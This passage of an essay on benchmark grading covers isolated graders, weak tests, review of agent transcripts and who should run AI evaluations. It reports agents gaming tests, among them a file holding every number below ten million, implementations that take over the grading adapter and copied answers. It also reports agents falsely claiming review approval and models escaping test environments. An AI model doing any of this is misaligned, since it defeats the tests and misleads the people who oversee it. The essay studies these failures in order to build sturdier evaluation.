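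BenchShield was right in 121 of the 126 runs where it reached a conclusion, the 96% accuracy Zheng and colleagues report. Accuracy drops to 84% if Inconclusive counts as an error. BenchShield marked no cheating run as Checked, which matters most to someone who wants to rely on a clean result. The 34 honest runs without an open route were probably easy cases, because they used the tasks' reference solutions instead of a working agent.

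False accusations could be a bigger problem in practice than in this test, where 60 of the 144 runs involved cheating. Suppose an operator checks 1,000 runs on tasks with an open route, and agents use that route in 20 of them. At the rates in the table, BenchShield would correctly flag about 17 runs and wrongly flag about 59. The estimate of 59 is rough because it is based on only three errors, but someone should still review a flagged run before canceling its score.

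The language model that saw only transcripts was 36% accurate on 40 transcripts, while the 96% figure comes from 126 runs. Because the samples differ, the gap between the two figures is not an exact measure of how much the recorded events improve accuracy.

Recorded events also don't always reveal cheating. In the task where the agent's function read the expected decision from the calling program, the agent had written only files it was allowed to write, so the fixed rules found no violation. BenchShield caught the cheating because one of its language models read the submitted function. This review raises the cost to between $5 and $10 per run. The fixed rules alone take less than two minutes and need no model, so an operator could apply them to every run and save the full review for more important results.

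SplitBench leaves such reviews to other software or to people, but it stores what they would need. It keeps its own record of every request to the model, along with the agent's transcript, which it treats as untrusted. Houlamy and colleagues recommend that a person decide what to do with a reviewer's findings. The agent writes its own transcript and could use it to mislead an automated reviewer, so the findings should not change the verdict automatically.

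Like SplitBench, BenchShield stores the evidence from each run, so an operator can recompute the part of the integrity verdict that depends on fixed rules. If the developers correct a rule, they can apply the new version to old runs without rerunning the agents. They can't recover anything BenchShield did not record. BenchShield records what an agent did inside its container from the agent's tool calls, and it misses network connections that a program opens without a standard download command.

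## What a protected grader still gets wrong, and what it costs

A grader that the agent cannot influence can still be wrong about the work. For example, 64 attempts passed SplitBench without solving the task. Two agents independently classified the cause of each of these passes and disagreed about only one.

| Cause | Attacker without the grading code | Attacker with it | Total | What would have prevented the pass |
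|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tests | 14 | 33 | 47 | Stricter acceptance conditions |
| Public answers | 7 | 5 | 12 | Unpublished test inputs |
| Faked implementation | 0 | 3 | 3 | Stricter acceptance conditions |
| Error in the conversion | 1 | 1 | 2 | A careful reading of the conversion |

### Tests that accept the wrong work

The 47 passes through weak tests came from 34 of the 180 tasks. In one of these tasks, count-dataset-tokens from Terminal-Bench, the agent has to count the tokens in a dataset and save the answer in a file. The test passes any file that contains the right number. In one attempt, the agent submitted a file containing every number below ten million, which was certain to include the right one. The trusted program kept the expected count secret and carried out the check correctly, but the agent could pass without counting anything. A test that accepts only a file with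 a single number would reject this submission.

SplitBench did not introduce these weaknesses. When Houlamy and colleagues ran the original graders on the same 47 submissions, 40 passed, and the other seven failed for reasons unrelated to the attack.

Several of the other weak tests have faults that could occur in any grader. One task asks for a filter that removes scripts from web pages, but its test skips any page where the filter reports an error. A filter that refuses every page with a script therefore passes, and counting refusals as failures would prevent this. In an image-rendering task, a one-pixel image can get a passing similarity score, so the test should check the size first. Another task requires a program to stay within a memory limit, but its test relies on statistics the program prints about itself. Fixing this would require measuring memory from outside the program, which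 SplitBench cannot do.

The simplest test submissions would catch some faults of this kind. *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (Kang, 2025) describes a task from the benchmark TAU-bench in which a user asks an agent to cancel and refund a non-refundable ticket. The agent should find out that the ticket can't be refunded and refuse, but an agent that does nothing also passes. Running the grader before any agent had started would have revealed the problem. Finding subtler faults takes people who know the subject. Kang reports that 31% of the programs by the company Sakana AI that KernelBench had passed were incorrect.

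Tests can also check the right behaviour but leave out much of what a user wants. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of open-source projects reviewed agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that OpenAI had checked for quality. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. A team that accepts code based on tests alone would have accepted all of those solutions. METR does not treat the rejection rate as a limit on what the agents can do, because they could not revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would. The agents also date from 2024 and 2025.

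The three faked implementations exploited a limit of judging code by the values it returns. SplitBench's adapter has to load the submitted code to run it, so the code can take over the adapter and supply the right values by other means. In one DeepSWE task, the agent had to add rolling-window statistics, such as moving averages, to the narwhals library. The submission instead passed the test's requests to pandas, an established library that already computes these statistics. The trusted program accepted the values because they were correct. The original graders rejected all three submissions, but only because the attacker had written them for SplitBench's adapter. Houlamy and colleagues consider a similar takeover of the original graders easier, since the submission could report a pass directly.

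### Right answers obtained the wrong way

In the telecom task from Terminal-Bench 3, ten tests check the submitted file's format and how well its groups of billing records match the correct ones. Zheng and colleagues report that the agent that downloaded the published groups and the agent that worked from the records both received the full reward.

Moving the grader further from the agent would not have helped. The tests already ran in a separate environment, and the agent's file arrived through the permitted channel with the right contents. Comparing that file with the correct groups cannot show how the agent produced it. Under BenchShield, the task's author therefore writes down what the tests cannot check. For this task, the author allowed network access but forbade using the published groups, and asked reviewers to determine whether the agent inferred the groups from the records or copied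 them.

Sometimes the author can avoid the question by asking the agent to submit something else. If the agent had to submit its grouping program, the grader could run it on unpublished records, for which the downloaded groups would be useless. This makes the task harder, because the program must also work on records the agent has never seen. The author also has to prepare more data.

How the agent got its answer does not always matter. A company that only wants its billing records grouped might be happy to learn that a correct list already exists. But a benchmark operator can't use a copied list to judge whether an agent can group records, and a developer who rewards the copy in training teaches the model to look for existing answers. The acceptance conditions should therefore specify whether the agent may use existing solutions.

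### Reviewing how the agent worked

When the agent's method matters, someone has to examine the record of the run. According to NIST, reading every transcript by hand can take too long, and spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating. CAISI therefore used a language model to search its evaluation logs, and people then validated each case of successful cheating that NIST reported.

The agent writes much of this record. Even SplitBench's own copy of the requests to the model proves only what the agent sent, which may be false. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes coding agents in real use that falsely claimed approval from review agents.

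A truthful transcript may also not contain enough evidence to detect reward hacking. Zheng and colleagues tested a language model on transcripts alone. By majority vote over three answers, it missed 65% of the runs with reward hacking and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the others. The people who labelled the runs also used the grader's source code to determine which attempts could have affected the score, the outcome record to determine whether an attempt did, and the environment's configuration to determine whether the opportunity had existed. An operator who asks for a review should supply all of these.

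Houlamy and colleagues advise leaving the decision to a person, which makes sense because the agent writes the transcript. If an automated reviewer could overturn verdicts, it would become a trusted component, and the agent's text would influence the score again. People can be misled too, but a person can set the agent's account aside and look for evidence that the agent did not write.

Nobody can read thousands of training attempts, but a developer can have people review a sample and then repair or remove the tasks where agents found a shortcut. Subtracting reward whenever an automated reviewer finds a transcript suspicious is riskier, because training would favour agents whose transcripts look innocent, whether or not they had stopped cheating.

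A review also has to be fair to the agent. Zheng and colleagues' software attributes a problem to the task's design unless a reviewer has positive evidence that the agent was responsible. An operator who disqualifies a run should report the disqualification next to the original verdict, so readers can see that the work passed the tests and why it did not count.

### When the grader rejects correct work

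NIST says that scoring functions must capture the evaluator's intent as well as resist manipulation. A grader that resists manipulation can still fail to capture that intent by rejecting correct work, and separating the grader from the agent does not fix a bad test.

OpenAI's experience with SWE-bench Verified shows how hard such tests are to find. In 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed free of serious faults. Epoch AI later estimated that 5–10% of these were still flawed. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found that 59.4% of the 138 (about 82) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

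The rate for the whole benchmark is lower, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed. But even if the rest have no faults, those 82 problems are 16% of the 500, well above Epoch AI's estimate.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a detail missing from the description. One problem was to change Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that its diagrams would show the types written in the code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails before the first test runs. The ABS task's test requires the error for a step of 0 to begin with "slice step cannot be 0". If the instruction had not specified this wording, the task would have had the same fault, because an interpreter that correctly rejected a step of 0 with a different message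 would have failed.

In another 18.8% of the audited problems, the tests checked behaviour that the description did not ask for. One problem, from the mathematics library SymPy, describes one fault in a function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

These faults favour models that have seen the answers, because overly strict tests reject models that solve the problem from its description alone. OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and in its reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. If nobody could pass the 82 faulty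 problems honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and considered 249 broken (34.1% of the benchmark). In a separate review, agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken (27.4%). OpenAI put the figure at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so more tasks may be broken.

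Some of the faulty tasks accepted incomplete work instead of rejecting correct work. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent-assisted review did so for only 4.1%. Operators who use agents to audit their tests may therefore miss more of the weak ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

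False passes and wrong rejections affect different models, so they do not cancel out. Kang reports that correcting the errors in SWE-bench Verified changes about 24% of its leaderboard rankings. In training, a wrong rejection withholds the reward from correct behaviour and gives the agent more reason to manipulate the grader, since honest work cannot pass.

### An appeal that keeps the boundary closed

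Sealing a grader makes its mistakes harder to report. An agent that receives only "fail", or nothing, cannot tell whether the test or its own work is at fault. If it could read the failing test, it might notice that the test requires a function name the task never mentioned, and point this out.

The operator can let the agent object without giving it access to the grader. When the agent submits its work, it could also write a note, with a size limit, saying where the instruction seems ambiguous and how the agent interpreted it. The note would go to the operator separately from the submission, so the program that issues the verdict would never read it. Because the agent has to write the note before it knows the verdict, it cannot use appeals to probe the hidden tests.

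Many of these notes will be wrong. In transcripts that UK AISI reviewed, several agents often gave up on difficult tasks, and about 30% of their messages claimed the task could not be solved with the information provided. So the operator needs a way to choose which objections to investigate. Repeated failure is a useful sign because it does not depend on what any agent says. OpenAI selected problems for its first audit this way, and more than half turned out to be faulty. The evidence would be stronger still if several capable agents failed the same test but passed all the others.

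Reviewers should form their own opinion before they read the agent's note. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers looked at the instruction, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the transcript and the automated analysis. If reviewers agree that a test is wrong, the operator should correct the test instead of changing one agent's verdict. The corrected grader then has to pass its qualification tests again before the operator regrades every affected submission. SplitBench's stored evidence is enough for regrading if only the comparison has changed, but a new test input requires running the saved submission again.

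The agent doesn't need a reply. A reply that explains which test was wrong would reveal hidden data, so the operator should count it as feedback or wait to send it until the task is no longer in use. When the operator corrects a training task, later attempts benefit even though nobody has told the agent.

People outside the organisation also need a way to object, and somebody has to be responsible for answering them. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes an outsider's audit of the whole benchmark, which found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable, some because their tests required exact class names. The auditor reported this to the project's repository and got no reply.

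### What the separation costs

Separating the agent from the grader had little effect on how long agents worked. In Houlamy and colleagues' trial, Claude Sonnet 5.5's median attempt took 157 seconds in SplitBench and 152 in the original set-up, and GPT-6.1 Sol's took 280 and 279. Grading needs more computing, however. The ABS task, for instance, uses one environment to build the interpreter and one for each of its four cases. An operator with enough machines can run the four cases at the same time, so the delay need not grow with the number of cases.

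Rewriting the tests costs more, about $10 for the median task. The agents used a median of more than 18 million tokens per task, and 92% of all the tokens were text that they reread at each step. In 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, the agents left the regression tests relying on the original test program's report, because a single task can have thousands of these tests. A submission could therefore hide that it had broken an existing feature.

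A separate grader also loses context. When SplitBench copies a submission, it keeps each file's contents, its type and whether it is executable, but not software that the agent installed outside the declared directories, even if the work depends on it. The grader also loses the reasons behind the work. An agent that chose a sensible reading of an unclear instruction could defend its choice to a person, but a program that compares values only detects that the result differs from the expected one.

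Fourteen Terminal-Bench tasks, 16% of that benchmark, did not fit SplitBench's design at all:

- Five needed special privileges or changes to system directories. SplitBench removes all special privileges from its test environments.
- Four set a speed target. The submission controls the environment where it runs, so a time measured there could be false.
- Three asked for a process that was still running at the end, which a copy of the files does not include.
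- Two asked for results that no declared set of directories could cover.

An author can adapt some of these tasks. For example, instead of leaving a server running, the agent could submit a program that starts one, and the grader could launch it in a fresh environment. The task would then no longer test whether the agent can leave a working machine behind. If the author dropped such tasks instead, the benchmark would contain less system administration, and its scores would be weaker evidence about that kind of work.

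### Public or secret grading code

Keeping the grading code secret makes attacks harder. SplitBench's attacker succeeded less often when it couldn't read the code, and the difference came mainly from tasks with weak tests. It beat 20 of those 34 tasks only when it could read the code. It also needed the code for all three of its faked implementations.

However, the tests for those 20 tasks were equally weak whether or not the attacker could see them. An agent might guess what a test checks, find a leaked copy, or discover the weakness by chance over thousands of training attempts. An operator who relies on secrecy may also have less reason to repair the tests.

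Publishing the code exposes careless mistakes both to attackers and to people who can correct them. In SplitBench's version of the chess task, a comment in the judging code contained the expected answer. The attacker read it, but Houlamy and colleagues point out that a careful human reader would have noticed it too. The other conversion error, a grader that never tested the server the agent had set up, was just as visible.

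Publishing the code without the hidden data lets outsiders find only some of the faults. Someone could see from the first lines of the Pylint test that it imports a function the task description doesn't mention. To find the SymPy fault, they would have to compare the test cases with the description. But public test cases may end up in a model's training data, so OpenAI recommends writing tasks privately and password-protecting published datasets. It gives the example of its own benchmark, GDPval, for which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the solutions. OpenAI acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources.

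A reasonable compromise is to publish the grading code, keep the current test cases private, and release old cases when new ones replace them. Outsiders can then check the retired tests and judge whether to trust the current ones. An operator who knows that some tests are weak can fix them before publishing the code, but should still test the grader against an attacker that has read the code.

### When a lighter arrangement is enough

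Whether a verdict justifies these costs depends mostly on how much harm a false pass would do, whether a person examines the work before it counts, and how many attempts the verdict will be used to choose among.

| Situation | Arrangement that is enough | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tests its own work and the result decides nothing | The agent's own environment | The agent may believe that faulty work is correct |
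| A person reads every change before accepting it, and mistakes are easy to undo | The project's original tests, run on a clean copy | The reader may miss faults that the tests do not cover |
| The work is a file that nobody has to run | A small trusted program that reads the file, with a size limit | Weak acceptance conditions or published answers |
| A team compares a few models internally and reads the passing submissions | A separate verifier, with its files hidden until grading | A forged result may escape the reader |
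| The result is a running service or needs special privileges | A scorer outside the agent's environment that requests values from it, followed by a person's inspection | The values come from an environment the agent has altered |
| The verdict sets a public ranking, a training reward or automatic acceptance into a product | No lighter arrangement; use split verification with unpublished inputs where the task allows it | Weak tests, wrong rejections and correct answers obtained by forbidden methods |

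## Deciding which organisation runs the grader

Split verification keeps the verdict out of the agent's reach, but the company that built the agent may still own the whole arrangement. It can then choose the tests, the settings and the results it announces, and it gains from a high score. In a test of dangerous capabilities it may gain from a low score, since a high one could delay a release. This interest can affect the result even if everyone is honest, because people usually look harder for mistakes in a score that disappoints them.

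### Four roles

Different organisations can write the acceptance conditions, keep the hidden data, run the evaluation and publish the result. For each role, the table lists the risk of giving it to the agent's developer and a better choice of organisation for a public score.

| Role | What the developer could do | Who should hold the role |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the acceptance conditions | Choose tasks and criteria that suit its own model | Whoever will rely on the verdict, or a body with no stake in it |
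| Keeping the hidden data | Train or tune the model on the tests | An outsider with no model in the ranking |
| Running the evaluation | Pick the most favourable settings, or repeat the test until the score is good | An outsider, with the developer's advice on settings |
| Publishing the result | Announce good results and hold back bad ones | The outsider that ran the evaluation, by a deadline agreed in advance |

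A developer that grades training attempts can reasonably hold all four roles, because it suffers most from a wrong reward. The staff who tune the model still shouldn't see the final held-out tasks. In deployment, the client relies on the verdict, so a firm that pays a vendor's agent to add slicing to ABS should write the conditions and keep the tests itself, and not accept the vendor's grader as proof.

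### Control of the harness

Whoever runs an evaluation also chooses the harness, the software that gives the model its prompts and tools and controls what it remembers between steps. In September 2026, the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation showed how much this choice matters when it tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games whose rules the agent has to work out.

ARC Prize used two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Those scores come from different reasoning settings,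 but the gap is wider when both harnesses use the "high" setting, 54.8% against 99.9%. ARC Prize held the semi-private games and ran the test in both cases, so OpenAI's features changed the score even though the tests stayed the same.

OpenAI had argued in July that the standard arrangement measured its models badly. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, and its products keep it too, so the lower score understated how well the model would perform for customers.

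An interface that removes something a model has learned to rely on isn't neutral, even if every model gets the same one. But scores from each company's preferred harness can't show which model is better under equal conditions, and ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning that OpenAI's features preserve. ARC Prize now reports both results with labels. It could test OpenAI's features without giving up control of the scoring or publication, so a developer can advise on the harness without running the evaluation.

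Publishing both numbers did not prevent confusion. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread was between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. The outlet admits that it published the comparison too. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

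### Who could see FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of hundreds of original mathematics problems, many at research level, that Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It had access to all the problem statements, and to all the solutions except those for a 50-problem holdout that Epoch AI was still completing. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

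Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It announced the benchmark in November 2024 but did not name OpenAI until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model. Even then, it did not explain who owned the problems or could see them. Many of the mathematicians who had contributed problems did not know these details.

In the LessWrong forum discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Outsiders can't check this promise, and it doesn't obviously cover milder uses, such as choosing between two versions of a model by their FrontierMath scores.

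The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that this was not a real holdout, because OpenAI would still see the problem statements. He wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. His objection is fair, because a company that has the statements could pay mathematicians to solve them or train its model on similar problems.

The arrangement is stricter for the hardest problems, called Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, and that Epoch AI holds out the other 20 completely. In the three easier tiers, OpenAI has all 290 private problems and 237 of the solutions.

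A holdout can show whether access has helped, because a model that has learned the answers should do better on the problems its developer could see. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems in the easier tiers whose solutions OpenAI had, and 42% of the others. In Tier 4 it did better on the held-out problems, solving 55% of them and 25% of the visible ones. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, also did better on the held-out problems in Tier 4, solving 10 of 20, compared with 5 of the other 28, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

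These results don't clearly show that OpenAI's access raised its scores, but they can't rule it out. With only 53 withheld solutions in the easier tiers, the margin of error on the difference is about 15 percentage points, so a leak that raised scores by 10 points could easily go unnoticed. In Tier 4, the held-out problems may be easier. An evaluator can avoid that doubt by choosing the holdout at random and checking whether models from companies without access show the same difference in scores.

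Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. It now states on its benchmark pages that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. On its *FrontierMath* page, Epoch AI also offers paid access to the grading programs for a later collection of unsolved problems, and commits to treating all buyers alike and giving none exclusive access. Equal access is fairer to OpenAI's competitors, but it still lets companies buy the programs that grade their own models.

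### Sending hidden tests to the company's servers

A company that keeps its model's weights private also runs the servers, so an evaluator may have to send its hidden tests to the company it is testing. How much this reveals depends on the task. In the ABS task under split verification, the model's provider receives the instruction, the code the agent reads and any expressions it tries. It doesn't receive the 109 test inputs, because the interpreter runs on those after the model has finished. In FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3, the problem itself is secret, and the model must receive it to attempt it. A model judge may also need the rubric and the reference answer, so an evaluator should not use a judge that runs on the tested company's servers.

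ARC Prize calls the games it uses for commercial models "semi-private" for this reason. Under its testing policy, every provider must agree not to retain the data, and web search stays off because a query could leak a task. ARC Prize acknowledges that some leakage is still possible, so it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year and watches for changes in the gap between public and semi-private scores.

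A provider's terms can make such an agreement impossible. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, to defend against misuse. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* says that this overrode existing zero-retention agreements. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 under those terms. Anthropic had a serious reason for the rule, but the public went without an independent score. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that in September Anthropic introduced a system that it said gave customers the same privacy as zero retention. An evaluator would still have to trust the company's account of what happens on its servers.

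Hosting also lets the company decide which model answers. In another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 declined about 35% of the tasks and passed them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Only a separate log entry showed the switch. An evaluator who overlooked it would have credited Fable 5 with another model's work. The evaluators reported separate results for the tasks Fable 5 completed alone and for the two models' combined work.

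If a model's weights are public, the evaluator can run it without using the developer's servers. To protect its problems, Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on the servers of Fireworks, a hosting company. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that the model performed equally well there on public benchmarks. However, so many requests failed that Epoch AI used a random sample of 100 problems from the easier tiers, which made the score less precise. The evaluator also has to trust the host, though a host with no model in the ranking has less to gain from the tests.

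If the model's weights are private, protecting both the model and the evaluator's tests would need technical means that are not yet routine. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect the tests especially poorly, and explores cryptography and specialised hardware as ways to protect both.

Some benchmarks don't need secret answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 mathematical problems that were open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean within a fixed budget, so there is no answer key to leak. This protection lasts only until someone publishes a solution, and it suits few kinds of work outside mathematics.

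### What outsiders and insiders each get wrong

Outside evaluators often lack the time and access to test a model well. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers describe getting days instead of weeks before a release. They often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes these problems to companies giving access voluntarily, which means "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish a result the company dislikes, even if the company doesn't pay them.

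Technical faults can also lower the score that an outside grader records. Epoch AI recorded 2% for xAI's Grok 4 on FrontierMath's Tier 4, but connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI generally marked such problems as wrong. xAI had paid for the evaluation and supplied computing credits. Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and says it publishes every result. The 2% score suggests that the payment did not buy a favourable result.

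A company's own staff can avoid most of these difficulties, but readers then can't tell how much of the score comes from the company's choices. Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's FrontierMath runs for o3, so it could only suggest why the results might differ from its own. OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computing power, or the cause might have been a different set of problems, 180 instead of 290. Simply choosing which result to publish can also raise a score. If a company tests five equally good set-ups, each with a standard error of 2 points, and publishes the best result, it will be about 2.3 points too high on average.

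The company and an outside grader can also share the work. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* includes 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI conducted and Epoch AI graded. This arrangement lets the company use its best settings without needing the answer key. But a grader that receives only final answers can't tell whether the company discarded weaker runs or gave the model extra help. Agreeing on the number of runs beforehand and collecting every log would make both easier to detect.

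None of this helps if the company alone decides whether anyone hears of the result. In *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*, 2026), Thorsten Holz argues that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify, because people outside the labs have little access to evaluations of unreleased models or to containment experiments. He points to recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had got beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. He credits the companies for reporting this, but says that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what happened. A victim might notice a break-in but could not reconstruct the evaluation that led to it. Outsiders therefore need access to the evidence as well as permission to run their own tests.

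### What an evaluator should disclose

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to report six things, as far as security and confidentiality allow. The table applies them to ARC Prize's lower score for Astra.

| What to disclose | Example: the 62.7% score |
|---|---|
| The claim | How models compare under one minimal interface |
| The content of the evaluation | Unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the agent must infer |
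| The tested system | GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort, on the Standard harness |
| The budget | $26,098 |
| Elicitation, or how the evaluator drew out the model's best performance | Only the notes that the model chose to keep |
| Validity checks | A comparison of public and semi-private scores |

The claim that the score is meant to support comes first because it determines which harness is suitable. OpenAI recommends the strongest credible harness to show what a model can do, and a shared harness or a fixed set chosen beforehand to compare models. A larger token budget can also change the result. In a UK AISI security test, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the higher limit, so such a score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

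Validity checks should cover how any cheating affected the score. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating affected METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.4 can complete. The estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when reviewers disqualified the successes that came from reward hacking.

These are good requirements, although OpenAI has an interest in them. It asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline with Codex, its own agent software. The request is reasonable because many customers use Codex, but an evaluator should also test with agent software it chooses itself and report both scores. In return, OpenAI gives outsiders some of the access they need. METR and Apollo Research have used its models' reasoning records in evaluations since GPT-5.

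OpenAI's list leaves out who paid for the evaluation, who could see the hidden data, and who could delay or block publication. The FrontierMath case shows that readers need these three facts, and ARC Prize's policy covers them all. ARC Prize promises to name its donors, some of which are AI companies, and gives them no special access to the hidden games. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a company must stay out of decisions about testing it. ARC Prize publishes the result for an unreleased model within 30 days of the model's public release, and sponsors cannot extend that period.

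Published rules also let outsiders check whether an evaluator follows them. ARC Prize's policy caps each semi-private run at $10,000, but ARC Prize lists costs of $17,332 to $49,791 for Astra. Because both are public, readers can ask ARC Prize to explain the difference.
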